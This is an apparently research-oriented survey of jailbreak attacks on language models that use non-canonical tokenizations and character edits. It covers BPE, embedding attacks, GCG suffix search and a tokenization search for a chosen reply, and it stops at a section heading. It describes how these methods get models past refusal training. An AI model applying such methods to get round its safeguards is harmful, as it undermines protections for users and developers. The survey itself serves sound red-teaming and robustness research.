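# Non-canonical tokenizations and character-level attacks on language models

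## Text, tokens, embeddings and what an attacker may change

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into pieces called tokens, and a large language model receives a list of numbers for each token. The tokenizer always cuts a given string the same way, and the result is the string's canonical tokenization. The same set of tokens usually allows other cuts too. These non-canonical tokenizations spell exactly the same text, but the tokenizer never outputs them. A character-level edit also makes an input unfamiliar, but it does so by changing the string. Someone misspells a word, puts spaces inside it or adds characters that do not show on a screen, and the tokenizer then runs as usual on the changed string.

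Security researchers study such inputs because developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and that training may not carry over to text in an unusual form. In one better-known attack, someone who has the model's files alters the embeddings, the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. This works very well, but the altered numbers don't correspond to anything a person could type. In another, the attacker searches for ordinary tokens to add to the prompt, which produces real text but succeeds less often and takes far more computation. Non-canonical tokenizations and character-level edits seem likely to fall between these two in strength. Whether they do depends partly on exactly what each attacker may change, which is easier to see by following a word from the keyboard into the model.

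### From a word to a list of vectors

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an accented letter two and most emoji four. Tokenizers combine bytes into larger units, most often by byte-pair encoding (BPE). Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among the model families that use BPE.

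BPE first learns a list of merges from a body of text. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* uses a toy corpus of five words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The algorithm counts neighbouring pairs and finds u–g 20 times, p–u 17, u–n 16 and h–u 15, so it merges u and g into a new token, "ug". After that merge, u–n still occurs 16 times, h–ug occurs 15 times and p–u only 12, so the next merge makes "un" and the one after that makes "hug". The vocabulary now has ten tokens. A real tokenizer continues for tens of thousands of merges or more, and usually starts from bytes instead of letters so that it can encode every character.

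To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into the smallest units and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "hugs" starts as [h, u, g, s]. The first merge turns it into [h, ug, s], the second does not apply, and the third gives [hug, s]. The word "bug" never occurred in the corpus, but the same procedure encodes it as [b, ug].

This procedure does not optimize for sensible splits, or even for short ones. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing", yet its tokenizer encodes "Thing" as [T, hing]. It encodes the made-up word "Thinging" as three tokens, [T, hing, ing], although the two tokens [Th, inging] would be enough. "Canonical" means only that the tokenizer outputs the sequence.

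*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) explains that the tokenizer splits text at spaces before it looks up any merges, so a space inside a word guarantees different tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that, because BPE tokens do not cross whitespace, the same word between spaces also always gets the same token or tokens.

The last step replaces each token with a vector of D numbers, called its embedding. Every token has an ID, which is the row number of its embedding in the model's embedding table. In GPT-2 the token "the" has the ID 1169, while "t" and "he" have the IDs 83 and 258. Everything the model computes afterwards starts from these embeddings. If someone feeds it [t, he] in place of [the], it receives two vectors instead of one, and neither is the embedding of "the". No label marks the two inputs as the same word, so the model must have learned whatever it can do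 with the unusual version.

### The encoder, the decoder and the set T(x)

Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, define a tokenizer as three things together: a vocabulary, a function that encodes and a function that decodes. Write V for the vocabulary and V* for all finite sequences of its tokens. The encoder, enc, takes a string to a token sequence. The decoder, dec, takes a token sequence to a string by joining the tokens' characters end to end. For a tokenizer that loses no information,

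dec(enc(x)) = x for every string x.

The set of all tokenizations of x is then everything that decodes to it:

T(x) = { v in V* : dec(v) = x }.

The only canonical member of T(x) is enc(x). With the toy vocabulary above, T("hugs") has three members: [hug, s], [h, ug, s] and [h, u, g, s]. Yavuz and Meister's group use a smaller vocabulary of "a", "aa" and "aaa", which gives the string "aaa" four tokenizations, including the single token.

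*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example that recurs in the literature on attacks. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, encodes "penguin" as [p, enguin], but [peng, uin] and [p, e, n, g, u, i, n] spell the same word with tokens from the same vocabulary. A seven-letter word can be cut in six places, which allows at most 2⁶ = 64 tokenizations. The true number is smaller because every piece has to be in V. The maximum doubles with each additional letter, and T(x) is too large to list for a request of ordinary length.

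Although dec(enc(x)) = x, decoding a token sequence and encoding the result does not always return the same tokens. For example, [peng, uin] becomes [p, enguin]. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) notes that the encoder and decoder in BPE do not, in general, form a one-to-one correspondence. Decoding and encoding again is called retokenization, and it can be used to test whether a sequence is canonical. Vieira and colleagues prove that a token sequence v is canonical if and only if enc(dec(v)) = v. Some vocabularies contain two IDs for the same string, so two sequences can differ even if they split the text in the same places.

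*The Tokens Remember* (2026), a paper on attempts to edit or erase facts in a trained model, uses the same set T(x). According to the paper, the set matters because two tokenizations of one string set off different internal computations, so a developer who tests the model only on the canonical tokenization has tested only one of them.

### Refusals, and how researchers count their failures

Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model after it has learned from a very large amount of text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) use "alignment" narrowly, to mean this kind of training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

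The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the unwanted behaviour. It depends heavily on the judge and on how many attempts the attacker gets. Usually, a request counts as a success if any one of K responses passes the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack that succeeds 1% of the time reaches a rate of about 60% with 90 independent attempts per request. The judge can matter even more. The same researchers translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and recorded 96.0% success when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model graded the answers by a stricter rubric. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had merely translated the request back into English.

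The rubric came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A grading model decides whether the response refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The StrongREJECT score rescales the ratings and combines them:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

The StrongREJECT score runs from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for full and specific compliance. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses on the same scale. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The difference is especially relevant to garbled inputs, because a model that fails to understand a request will often neither refuse nor answer it, and a search for refusal phrases counts that as a success.

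### Moving vectors and swapping tokens

In an embedding attack the attacker leaves the model's weights alone and changes the vectors that go into it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append a few extra vectors to the request and adjust them until the model assigns a high probability to an answer that opens with agreement. The loss L is low when that opening is likely. At each step they compute how L changes with every number in the added vectors e, and move all of them a small distance α in the helpful direction:

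e ← e − α · sign(∇L).

They put no limit on how far the vectors may move. They also leave the request's vectors unchanged, because altering them risked degrading the model's output. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) instead shifts the vectors of the existing prompt tokens, by amounts small enough that the visible prompt stays the same. Both methods need access to the model's weights, because ordinary interfaces don't accept vectors.

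The search is short. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) got Llama 2 to produce the desired opening for every request in a standard set, using an average of 8.8 passes through the model.

A token-substitution attack has the same goal but may use only tokens from V. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced. It adds a suffix to the request and searches for the suffix tokens that give the lowest loss. Gradients are less useful here because one cannot change a token slightly. GCG therefore treats each token as a row selector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's row. The gradient with respect to that list estimates roughly how the loss would change if any given token in the vocabulary were in this position. These estimates are unreliable for a change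 as large as replacing a whole token, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random sample of single-token swaps from the shortlist, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats.

This takes much more work. GraySwanAI's *nanoGCG*, a common implementation, defaults to 250 rounds of 512 candidates for a suffix of about twenty tokens, or up to 128,000 trial inputs for one request. The results are also weaker on well-defended models. The embedding-attack gap is the difference in success between embedding attacks and token-substitution attacks on the same model. The comparison means little unless both attacks are also tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge.

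Part of this gap comes from the restriction to real tokens, and part comes from the difficulty of the search. Zou and colleagues tried four methods on one model, Vicuna, each looking for tokens that would make the model output a given string exactly. GCG succeeded in 88 of 100 cases and an older method, AutoPrompt, in 25. PEZ and GBDA, which optimize a continuous stand-in for the tokens, succeeded in none. Good suffixes therefore existed in at least 88 cases, and three of the four methods missed most or all of them. GCG surely misses some too, so a better search could narrow the gap without allowing the attacker any new kind of input.

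### The sets of permitted inputs

Schwinn and colleagues recommended in 2023 that every paper on attacks state its threat model, including the stage at which the attacker intervenes. They named two stages, the natural-language input and the embeddings. Token IDs lie between the two, and an attacker who uses non-canonical tokenizations intervenes there. A finer division gives each kind of attacker a set of inputs to choose from.

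| Set | What it contains | Example for "penguin" in Llama 3 | What the attacker sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free vectors | Any sequence of vectors of D numbers | The point halfway between the rows for "p" and "peng" | Vectors |
| All token sequences, V* | Any sequence of rows of the embedding table | [uin, peng] | Token IDs |
| Text-reachable sequences | enc(s) for any string s | [p, enguin] | Text |
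| T(x) for a fixed string x | Every sequence that spells x | [p, enguin], [peng, uin], [p, e, n, g, u, i, n] | Token IDs, except for enc(x) |
| Strings within k character edits of x | enc(s) for each such string s | enc("pengin"), enc("pen guin") | Text |

Some of these sets are nested. The encodings of strings within k edits are all text-reachable, all text-reachable sequences belong to V*, and looking up the embedding rows for any member of V* gives a sequence of free vectors. Each set is far larger than the one it contains. Vieira and colleagues show that the text-reachable share of V* falls exponentially as the permitted length grows, because each string has one canonical sequence and a rapidly growing number of others.

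GCG in principle searches V*, so it can find a suffix whose tokens can't be produced by entering text. Suppose its best suffix for GPT-2 contains [th, e]. If someone pastes the suffix into a chat window, the tokenizer encodes "the" as the single token [the], and the model receives an input that the search never tried. GraySwanAI's program applies the round-trip test by default, keeping only candidates that retokenization leaves unchanged. A token-substitution attack that applies this test therefore stays within the text-reachable set.

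T(x) lies inside V* but does not fit into the nesting, because it shares only one member with the text-reachable sequences. If a sequence is enc(s) for some string s and also spells x, then x = dec(enc(s)) = s, so the sequence is enc(x). T(x) and the edited strings therefore have only the unaltered input in common. Neither is a milder or stronger form of the other. An attacker can combine them by choosing a non-canonical tokenization of a misspelled string, and the resulting sequence belongs to neither set.

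The number of tokenizations and the number of edited strings also grow differently. With lower-case letters alone, 383 strings lie exactly one edit from "penguin" (7 by deletion, 175 by replacement and 201 by insertion), while the word has at most 64 tokenizations. A string of twenty letters has about a thousand strings one edit away and up to 524,288 tokenizations, though the vocabulary rules out most of these. Allowing more edits, spaces and the full range of Unicode characters enormously increases the number of edited strings. But each edit alters the text, whereas every tokenization in T(x) leaves it unchanged, and enough edits make the request illegible.

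A single edit can change the tokenization of more than the letters near it. When a space turns "penguin" into "pen guin", the tokenizer splits at the space first, so no token can contain letters from both sides. This rules out the token "enguin", which covered six of the seven letters.

### Two senses of "intermediate"

One could rank inputs, from embedding attacks to ordinary text, by how unusual they are to the model. Free vectors are the most unusual. Schwinn and colleagues find that their attack ends at vectors that correspond to no words, so no training text could have contained them. A non-canonical tokenization uses familiar embedding rows, but in a sequence that the tokenizer cannot output and that therefore never occurs in training data encoded in the standard way. A misspelled word gives a sequence that could occur in training and, for common typing errors, very probably did. On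 this scale, [peng, uin] is more unusual than "pengin".

Even if a model's training data contains only canonical tokenizations, the model may encounter others in use. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) argues that this does happen outside experiments. One likely source is the model's own output. A model generates tokens one at a time and gives some probability to every token in V, so it can produce [t, he] where the tokenizer would produce [the], and those tokens then stay in its context.

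The attacks also differ in the access they require, and ranking them by access gives a different order. An attacker may need more access to find an input than to send it. GCG needs gradients, and so the weights of some model, to find a suffix, but the suffix itself is text. Zou and colleagues found suffixes on small open models and then entered them into the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, with very uneven success. An embedding attack can't be transferred this way, because each model has its own embedding space and commercial interfaces don't accept vectors. A non-canonical tokenization requires an interface that accepts token IDs. Geh and colleagues state that a service that accepts only strings blocks their attack, and their search also needs the model's output probabilities. A misspelling requires only a text interface.

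A non-canonical tokenization leaves every letter of the request in place but is hard to deliver. A character edit is easy to deliver but visibly changes the request, unless the added characters are invisible. The practical importance of T(x) is narrower than its size suggests. Anyone who runs an open model can feed it any token IDs, but they can also run an embedding attack or fine-tune the refusals away. T(x) adds a real option for customers of a hosted model that accepts token IDs. Geh and colleagues note that some users need this access for fine-tuning or embedding jobs. For everyone else, the main use of T(x) is to test how far refusal training extends beyond the one tokenization it used.

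On either scale, both families of attack stay inside V*. A prompt of n tokens has |V|ⁿ possible values, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and these are isolated points in a continuous space of n × D dimensions. Recutting a string or changing its letters moves the input from one such point to another, possibly with a different n, but never to a point between them. Because free vectors include every token sequence of the same length, their lowest loss can never be higher than the lowest loss over those sequences. If a token attack appears to reach a better result than an embedding attack, the embedding search stopped too early or the judge measured something other than the loss. Schwinn and colleagues report a case of the second kind, in which their attacks sometimes made the model repeat one phrase, a success by the loss but close to worthless by StrongREJECT.

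Limited evidence suggests that an attacker gains a good deal from using vectors that lie between the rows of the embedding matrix. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) shifted the embeddings of ordinary inputs and then looked up the nearest token to each shifted vector. The internal representations had changed substantially, but the nearest tokens had stayed the same. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) started from vectors that already worked as an attack and replaced each with the nearest row. The attack consistently failed because the rounding moved the vectors further than it could tolerate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attributes the brittleness of gradient-based text attacks to this conversion from vectors back to tokens. However, rounding to the nearest row is a crude way to search for a token sequence,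 and a working one may still exist further away.

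## How models read alternative tokenizations of the same text

The set T(x) is usually too large to list, but counting its members is easy. Start at the end of the string and work backwards. Let W(i) be the number of ways to cut everything after the first i characters. At the end of the string nothing remains to cut, so W is 1 there. At every earlier position, find the tokens that could come next and add up W at the places where they end:

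W(i) = Σ W(j), over every j such that characters i + 1 to j form a token.

The word "hugs" can be tokenized in three ways with the toy vocabulary b, g, h, n, p, s, u, ug, un and hug. W(i) is the number of ways to tokenize the letters from position i to the end, counting positions from 0. Only "s" matches at position 3, so W(3) = 1. Only "g" matches at position 2, so W(2) = W(3) = 1. Both "u" and "ug" match at position 1, so W(1) = W(2) + W(3) = 2. Both "h" and "hug" match at position 0, so W(0) = W(1) + W(3) = 3.

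If someone writes the word twice without a space, "hugshugs" has 3 × 3 = 9 tokenizations, because no token in this vocabulary crosses the join and each copy keeps its own three options. Ten copies have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The number grows exponentially with length because the choices in separate parts of a text multiply. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" under Llama 2 and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their own abstract. (Six letters allow only 32 cuts. The higher figure presumably includes the space marker that Llama 2's tokenizer puts in front of a word.)

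The number of possible tokenizations also depends on how well the vocabulary covers the language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, by Ghosh and Jyothi, reports an average of about 10⁶⁰ tokenizations per Gujarati sentence with Gemma 3's tokenizer, but only about 13 with Qwen3's. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati into nearly the smallest possible pieces, which leaves few other ways to split it. Many Armenian sentences have only one tokenization under Qwen3.

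### Drawing a tokenization at random

Geh and colleagues (2024) store T(x) as a decision diagram. Each position in the string is a node, and each token that fits between two positions is an edge. Each path from the first node to the last is one tokenization of the string. The diagram for "hugs" has five nodes and six edges. For ten copies of the word, only 60 edges represent all 59,049 tokenizations, because the paths share edges. A program can compute W in a single pass over these edges.

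The program can use the same numbers to sample uniformly, giving every tokenization the same chance. At position i, it picks the edge to position j with probability W(j)/W(i). For "hugs", it starts with "h" with probability 2/3 and with "hug" with probability 1/3. After "h", it picks "u" or "ug" with equal probability, so each of the three tokenizations comes up a third of the time. If it gave every available edge the same chance instead, it would produce [hug, s] half the time.

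Uniform samples are almost never close to the canonical tokenization. The distance from one tokenization to another is the number of tokens that must be inserted to turn the first into the second; deletions are not counted. In Llama 3, [peng, uin] is at distance 2 from the canonical [p, enguin], and the letter-by-letter version is at distance 6, since it keeps the "p". In the toy example, the two non-canonical tokenizations of "hugs" are at distances 2 and 3. For ten copies of the word, the distances add up to about 17 on average and 30 at most, and only 156 of the 59,049 tokenizations are within distance 5. A sample is close only if nearly every word in it has its canonical tokenization, which becomes less likely with each added word. For a real tokenizer, Geh and colleagues found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that the number of tokenizations peaks at a distance of around half the string's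 length.

The rare tokenizations close to the canonical one can be studied by stacking several copies of the diagram in layers. A token that belongs to the canonical tokenization keeps the route in its current layer, and any other token moves it down one layer. The routes that start i layers above the bottom and finish on the bottom layer are exactly the tokenizations at distance i, and the program can sample uniformly among them. This takes little computation, since the layered diagrams had fewer than 1,600 edges for strings of 20 characters.

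Other samplers give very different results. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) introduced a sampler that runs the usual merges but skips each available one with probability p. Its output ranges from the canonical tokenization at p = 0 to single characters at p = 1. At p = 0.1, the usual setting in training, "hugs" is split into [hug, s] 81% of the time, [h, ug, s] 9% of the time and single letters 10% of the time. *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization* (2024) confirms that such samples are heavily biased and proposes a uniform sampler instead.

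"Random tokenization" means different things in different papers. *Broken Tokens?*, by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), samples uniformly, but only from tokenizations that split the canonical tokens further. Their method cannot produce [peng, uin], because it always keeps the canonical cut after "p". Ghosh and Jyothi sample from all of T(x).

Geh and colleagues found in 2024 that models usually give nearly all the probability of a short string to its canonical tokenization. There are exceptions, such as "tongueless", for which Gemma gives [tongue, less] a probability of 0.518 and the canonical tokenization only 0.474. But if a tokenization of an ordinary English sentence is sampled uniformly at random, it is normally one that the model would almost never write, so one might expect the model to make no sense of it.

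### Fifteen questions at increasing distance

Geh and colleagues tested this on three small models, Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion. They used 15 multiple-choice questions, five at each of three levels of difficulty. The easiest asks for the capital of France, and one of the hardest asks which region gave element 117 its name. For each question and each distance from the canonical tokenization, they sampled 128 tokenizations of the question and kept the four answer choices in canonical form. They counted a model as right if it gave the correct answer the highest probability.

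Mean accuracy fell smoothly as the distance from the canonical tokenization grew, and nearby tokenizations scored almost as high as the canonical one. An attacker who changes the tokenization a little at a time can therefore expect the request to stay intelligible for a while.

The test covers only 15 questions. The 128 samples make each point on the curve fairly precise for those questions, but the results may not hold for others. The smooth mean could also hide very uneven results. The curve would look the same whether every tokenization became slightly harder to read as distance increased or a small but steadily growing share made the question unreadable.

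### Twenty English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 20 benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models (models trained to answer requests). The benchmarks cover science questions, common sense, reading, trivia and mathematics. Retention is a model's accuracy on the altered input divided by its accuracy on the canonical input, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random tokenization: retention (standard deviation across benchmarks) | Character-level tokenization: retention (standard deviation) |
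|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% (5.2) | 90.8% (7.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% (7.1) | 79.4% (9.1) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% (14.7) | 62.0% (17.5) |

Qwen kept nine tenths of its accuracy when it received whole questions one letter at a time, which is remarkable for a model whose training included no deliberate variation of this kind. The figures for OLMo are much less impressive. The paper's abstract quotes only the best of the three when it says that models retain "up to" 93.4%.

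The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With random tokenization, Qwen lost nothing on TOFU, a set of general-knowledge questions, but lost 16.8 points on Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to. With single characters, it lost 26.6 points on Winograd and scored 45.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. OLMo, also given single characters, fell from 85.4% to 36.4% on the easier of two sets of school science questions. That is 43% retention, but guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model kept roughly a fifth of its accuracy above guessing. Retention on multiple-choice tests therefore tends to overstate how much of the question the model could still read.

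Models generally did worse on longer tokenizations. Zheng and colleagues varied the dropout probability in BPE-dropout from 0.1 to 0.9 and grouped the resulting inputs by their length relative to the canonical version. Average retention fell as this ratio rose (p = 0.003). All three models also did better when they could write a short answer than when they had to pick an option directly. They responded in canonical tokens however the input was tokenized, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this recent, canonically tokenized text helps the models as they continue.

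On some tasks, Llama-3.1-8B did better with an alternative tokenization:

| Task | Alternative | Canonical accuracy | Alternative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words for an acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing a description of some code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | Digits in threes from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

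Grouping digits from the right helps Llama with arithmetic because the same position in a group then always stands for the same power of ten. Llama's tokenizer groups them from the left, so it cuts 1000000 into [100, 000, 0] instead of [1, 000, 000]. Zheng and colleagues designed these four tasks because they expected alternative tokenizations to help, so the gains don't show how often they would help elsewhere. Alternative tokenizations can hurt even on spelling tasks. On CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, which asks models to manipulate letters, words and sentences, Llama lost 15.3 points when the text was split into single characters.

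### Recognizing a word and writing a fluent reply

All the models in those tables had gone through instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to base models, which have only learned to continue text, the output was garbled. One base model, asked for a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear". The researchers scored spelling by the share of output words found in a list of 10,000 common English words, and the base models of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 reached 0.317 at best. Most of the improvement over base models came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model trains on example requests with good responses.

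To find out which part of that stage was responsible, they fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times, changing one thing each time. The standard procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786. Including the request in the training loss, which normally covers only the response, made little difference, and neither did replacing the usual chat markers with the plain words "Question" and "Answer". Removing all separation between request and response lowered the score to 0.0698. When they kept the chat markers but replaced each request with the first part of its response, the score was only 0.181. The model apparently needs both a marked boundary and training data in which the text after the boundary replies to the text before it rather than continuing it.

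Their explanation is that both kinds of model recognize the words but treat the unusual tokens as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so when the text seems to contain typing errors, it produces more of them. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a clean reply however the request is written.

Two tests on single words support this. When the Llama-3.1-8B models had to repeat a word given in single letters and correct any errors, the base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. When they had to say which of two words was misspelled, one a real misspelling in canonical tokens and the other a correct word in single letters, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, about the same as guessing. So instruction tuning mostly added the ability to reply normally and did little to improve the model's ability to recognize the words. However, repeating one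 word is much easier than following a paragraph, so the test does not show that the base model follows long prompts equally well.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied the effect of retokenization, a switch to a non-canonical tokenization, on OLMo-2-7B at successive stages of its training. They gave the model programming problems in canonical and non-canonical form and compared the vectors that each layer computed at the last token of the prompt. As pretraining went on, the difference shrank but never disappeared in every layer they examined except the final one, where it grew on average. Typing errors in the prompt produced much the same pattern, which fits the idea that the model handles a non-canonical tokenization as it handles misspelled text.

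Jain and colleagues also measured how often the model solved the problems. Its success with non-canonical prompts rose slowly during pretraining and then sharply with supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that post-training plays a dominant role in making models insensitive to tokenization. But success with canonical prompts also jumped during fine-tuning, so much of the gain may come from the model getting better at answering programming questions, however they are tokenized.

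### Results in 27 languages

English is a favourable case, because tokenizers and training data both contain so much of it. In July 2026 Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the exercise in 27 languages with six tasks: two with short answers, in mathematics and reading, and four with multiple choice. They altered the whole prompt, including the answer options, and averaged five random draws. The three instruction-tuned models lost the following shares of their canonical accuracy:

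| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The paper calls Qwen the most robust of the three models. This is true for single characters, but Gemma lost slightly less under random tokenization. Llama and Qwen had almost the same canonical accuracy, 63.9% and 64.7%, yet Llama lost about twice as much. This counts against the suggestion in *Broken Tokens?*, based on a ranking of three models, that stronger models are generally more robust. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were slightly more robust. On reading questions, the loss under random tokenization was 14.6% for the 4B model, 12.0% for the 8B model and 10.8% for the 14B model, the largest model in the study.

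The languages that lost the most accuracy differed by model. As the tokenization of science questions became finer, Llama's accuracy fell steeply in German, French and Portuguese. Qwen stayed fairly stable in French and Portuguese but lost more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma did worst in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. English was among the most stable languages for all three. A shortage of training text may explain the results in Basque but can hardly explain why Llama did so badly in German and French.

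In a second experiment, Ghosh and Jyothi tested the models' internal representations by taking the final vector for a sentence and checking whether the nearest vector in another language belonged to its translation. With non-canonical tokens, scores fell most for Thai across the models. The large European languages had the best scores with canonical tokens and also some of the largest losses, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean lost less. Zheng and colleagues' small test in Chinese is consistent with this. Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 3.6 points on one benchmark and 2.0 on another when it received single characters.

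Part of the damage could come from length alone, since non-canonical tokenizations are usually longer. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated the science questions with tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Scores fell by only 0.1 points in English and 0.2 in Chinese, but by 7.8 in Hungarian and 5.3 in Arabic. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the gap largely persists, though their numbers support a weaker claim. The average loss over the 24 languages in that comparison was about 2.8 points, while on the same benchmark even the least affected model lost about 6.7 under unrestricted random tokenization. Length, or something that goes with it, seems to matter a good deal. The comparison can't separate the two, because a tokenization of nearly canonical length probably also shares most of its tokens with the canonical one.

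The two benchmark studies also disagree about which kind of task is more robust. Zheng and colleagues found short answers more robust than multiple choice, while Ghosh and Jyothi report the opposite. But in Ghosh and Jyothi's own data, Gemma lost less on the short-answer tasks than on any multiple-choice task when it received text as single characters. Neither result looks like a general rule.

### What an average leaves out

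Instruction-tuned models understand most alternative tokenizations of ordinary English text, in the sense that they usually still give the right answer. This holds less well for OLMo-2-7B than for Qwen, and less well for Hungarian than for English. It also concerns randomly sampled tokenizations, whereas an attacker can search for one that makes the model fail. If a question has 10²⁰ tokenizations and the model answers correctly on 90% of them, it still fails on 10¹⁹, and an experiment with five or even 128 samples can't rule out such failures.

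How much such a search can achieve depends on how the failures are distributed. A retention of 90% could mean that the model fails on a tenth of the questions under every tokenization and always gets the rest right, so the choice of tokenization would change nothing. It could also mean that the model fails on a tenth of the tokenizations of every question, so a handful of random tries would usually be enough to find a failure. The averages in both benchmark studies would be the same in either case.

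Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that the second picture is at least partly right. They gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct several non-canonical tokenizations of the same problem and had the model always choose the most probable next token, so any difference in the result came from the input. On programming and school mathematics, the share of problems that the model solved at least once rose as they tried more tokenizations. That share would have stayed flat if the model had solved each problem with either every tokenization or none. The model solved some programming problems only with a non-canonical tokenization, but on easy problems such a tokenization could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

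## Searching for the tokenization that changes a model's behaviour

Random tokenizations already change some of a model's answers. An attacker can go further by choosing a reply in advance and looking for the tokenization that makes this reply most likely. Write x for the text of the request, q for anything that comes before it in the prompt, and r for the reply that the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues define the task as finding

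v* = argmax p(r | q, v), over all v in T(x),

which means the tokenization v for which r has the highest probability. The model gives a probability for each token of r in turn, and the product of these is p(r | q, v). One pass through the model is enough to score one candidate, so the search does not need gradients.

Finding the exact answer is probably infeasible for requests of ordinary length. Counting tokenizations was easy because the number of ways to cut the end of a string does not depend on how one cuts the beginning. But the model processes all the tokens together, so a cut in the first word can alter how a cut in the last word affects the probability of a reply. A program therefore cannot work out the best ending once and reuse it.

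Geh and colleagues point to an earlier proof that a similar problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. However, an attacker only needs a tokenization that is good enough, while this kind of hardness concerns finding the best one in the worst case.

### Small steps through T(x)

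The practical alternative is to start from some tokenization and improve it a little at a time. Geh and colleagues define the neighbourhood of a tokenization v as all the tokenizations at distance 2 from it:

Ne(v) = { u in T(x) : d(v, u) = 2 }.

The distance d counts only insertions. Splitting a token into two pieces takes two insertions, and so does moving a cut, as when [p, enguin] becomes [peng, uin]. A merge takes only one, because a single new token replaces several old ones, so two merges in different places also lead to a neighbour.

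The toy vocabulary from earlier (b, g, h, n, p, s, u, ug, un and hug) shows how the size of a neighbourhood grows. For ten copies of "hugs" without spaces, the canonical tokenization has only 10 neighbours, because the only possible step is to split one "hug" into [h, ug]. The letter-by-letter tokenization has 180. Each copy allows two merges, "ug" or "hug", and each neighbour results from one merge in each of two copies. There are 45 pairs of copies and four combinations of merges for each pair. With twenty copies, the letter-by-letter tokenization has 760 neighbours, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number.

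The general argument is similar. A neighbour of v contains two new tokens. If v has n tokens, a new token can start in about n places, and if no token is longer than c characters, it can have at most c different lengths. That allows about n × c choices for each new token and (n × c)² for both. Since c is fixed for a given vocabulary, the neighbourhood grows at most with the square of n. The longest token has 31 characters in Gemma 2 and 128 in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but most tokens have fewer than 10, and the real neighbourhoods are much smaller than the limit. The canonical tokenization usually has a particularly small neighbourhood because it is usually the shortest tokenization.

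In a BPE vocabulary, small steps can reach every tokenization in T(x), because every token longer than one character came from merging two others. A search can undo the merges in v until only single characters remain, then apply the merges that produce any other tokenization of the same string.

The published proof mistakenly treats every undone or repeated merge as a step of distance 2, but a merge has distance 1. In the toy example, [h, u, g, s] is at distance 1 from both other tokenizations of "hugs", so a search that only takes steps of exactly 2 could never leave it. The proof works if the neighbourhood also includes tokenizations at distance 1. In a longer text, the search can usually make two merges at once, so the error probably makes little practical difference.

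### A search on a letter-counting question

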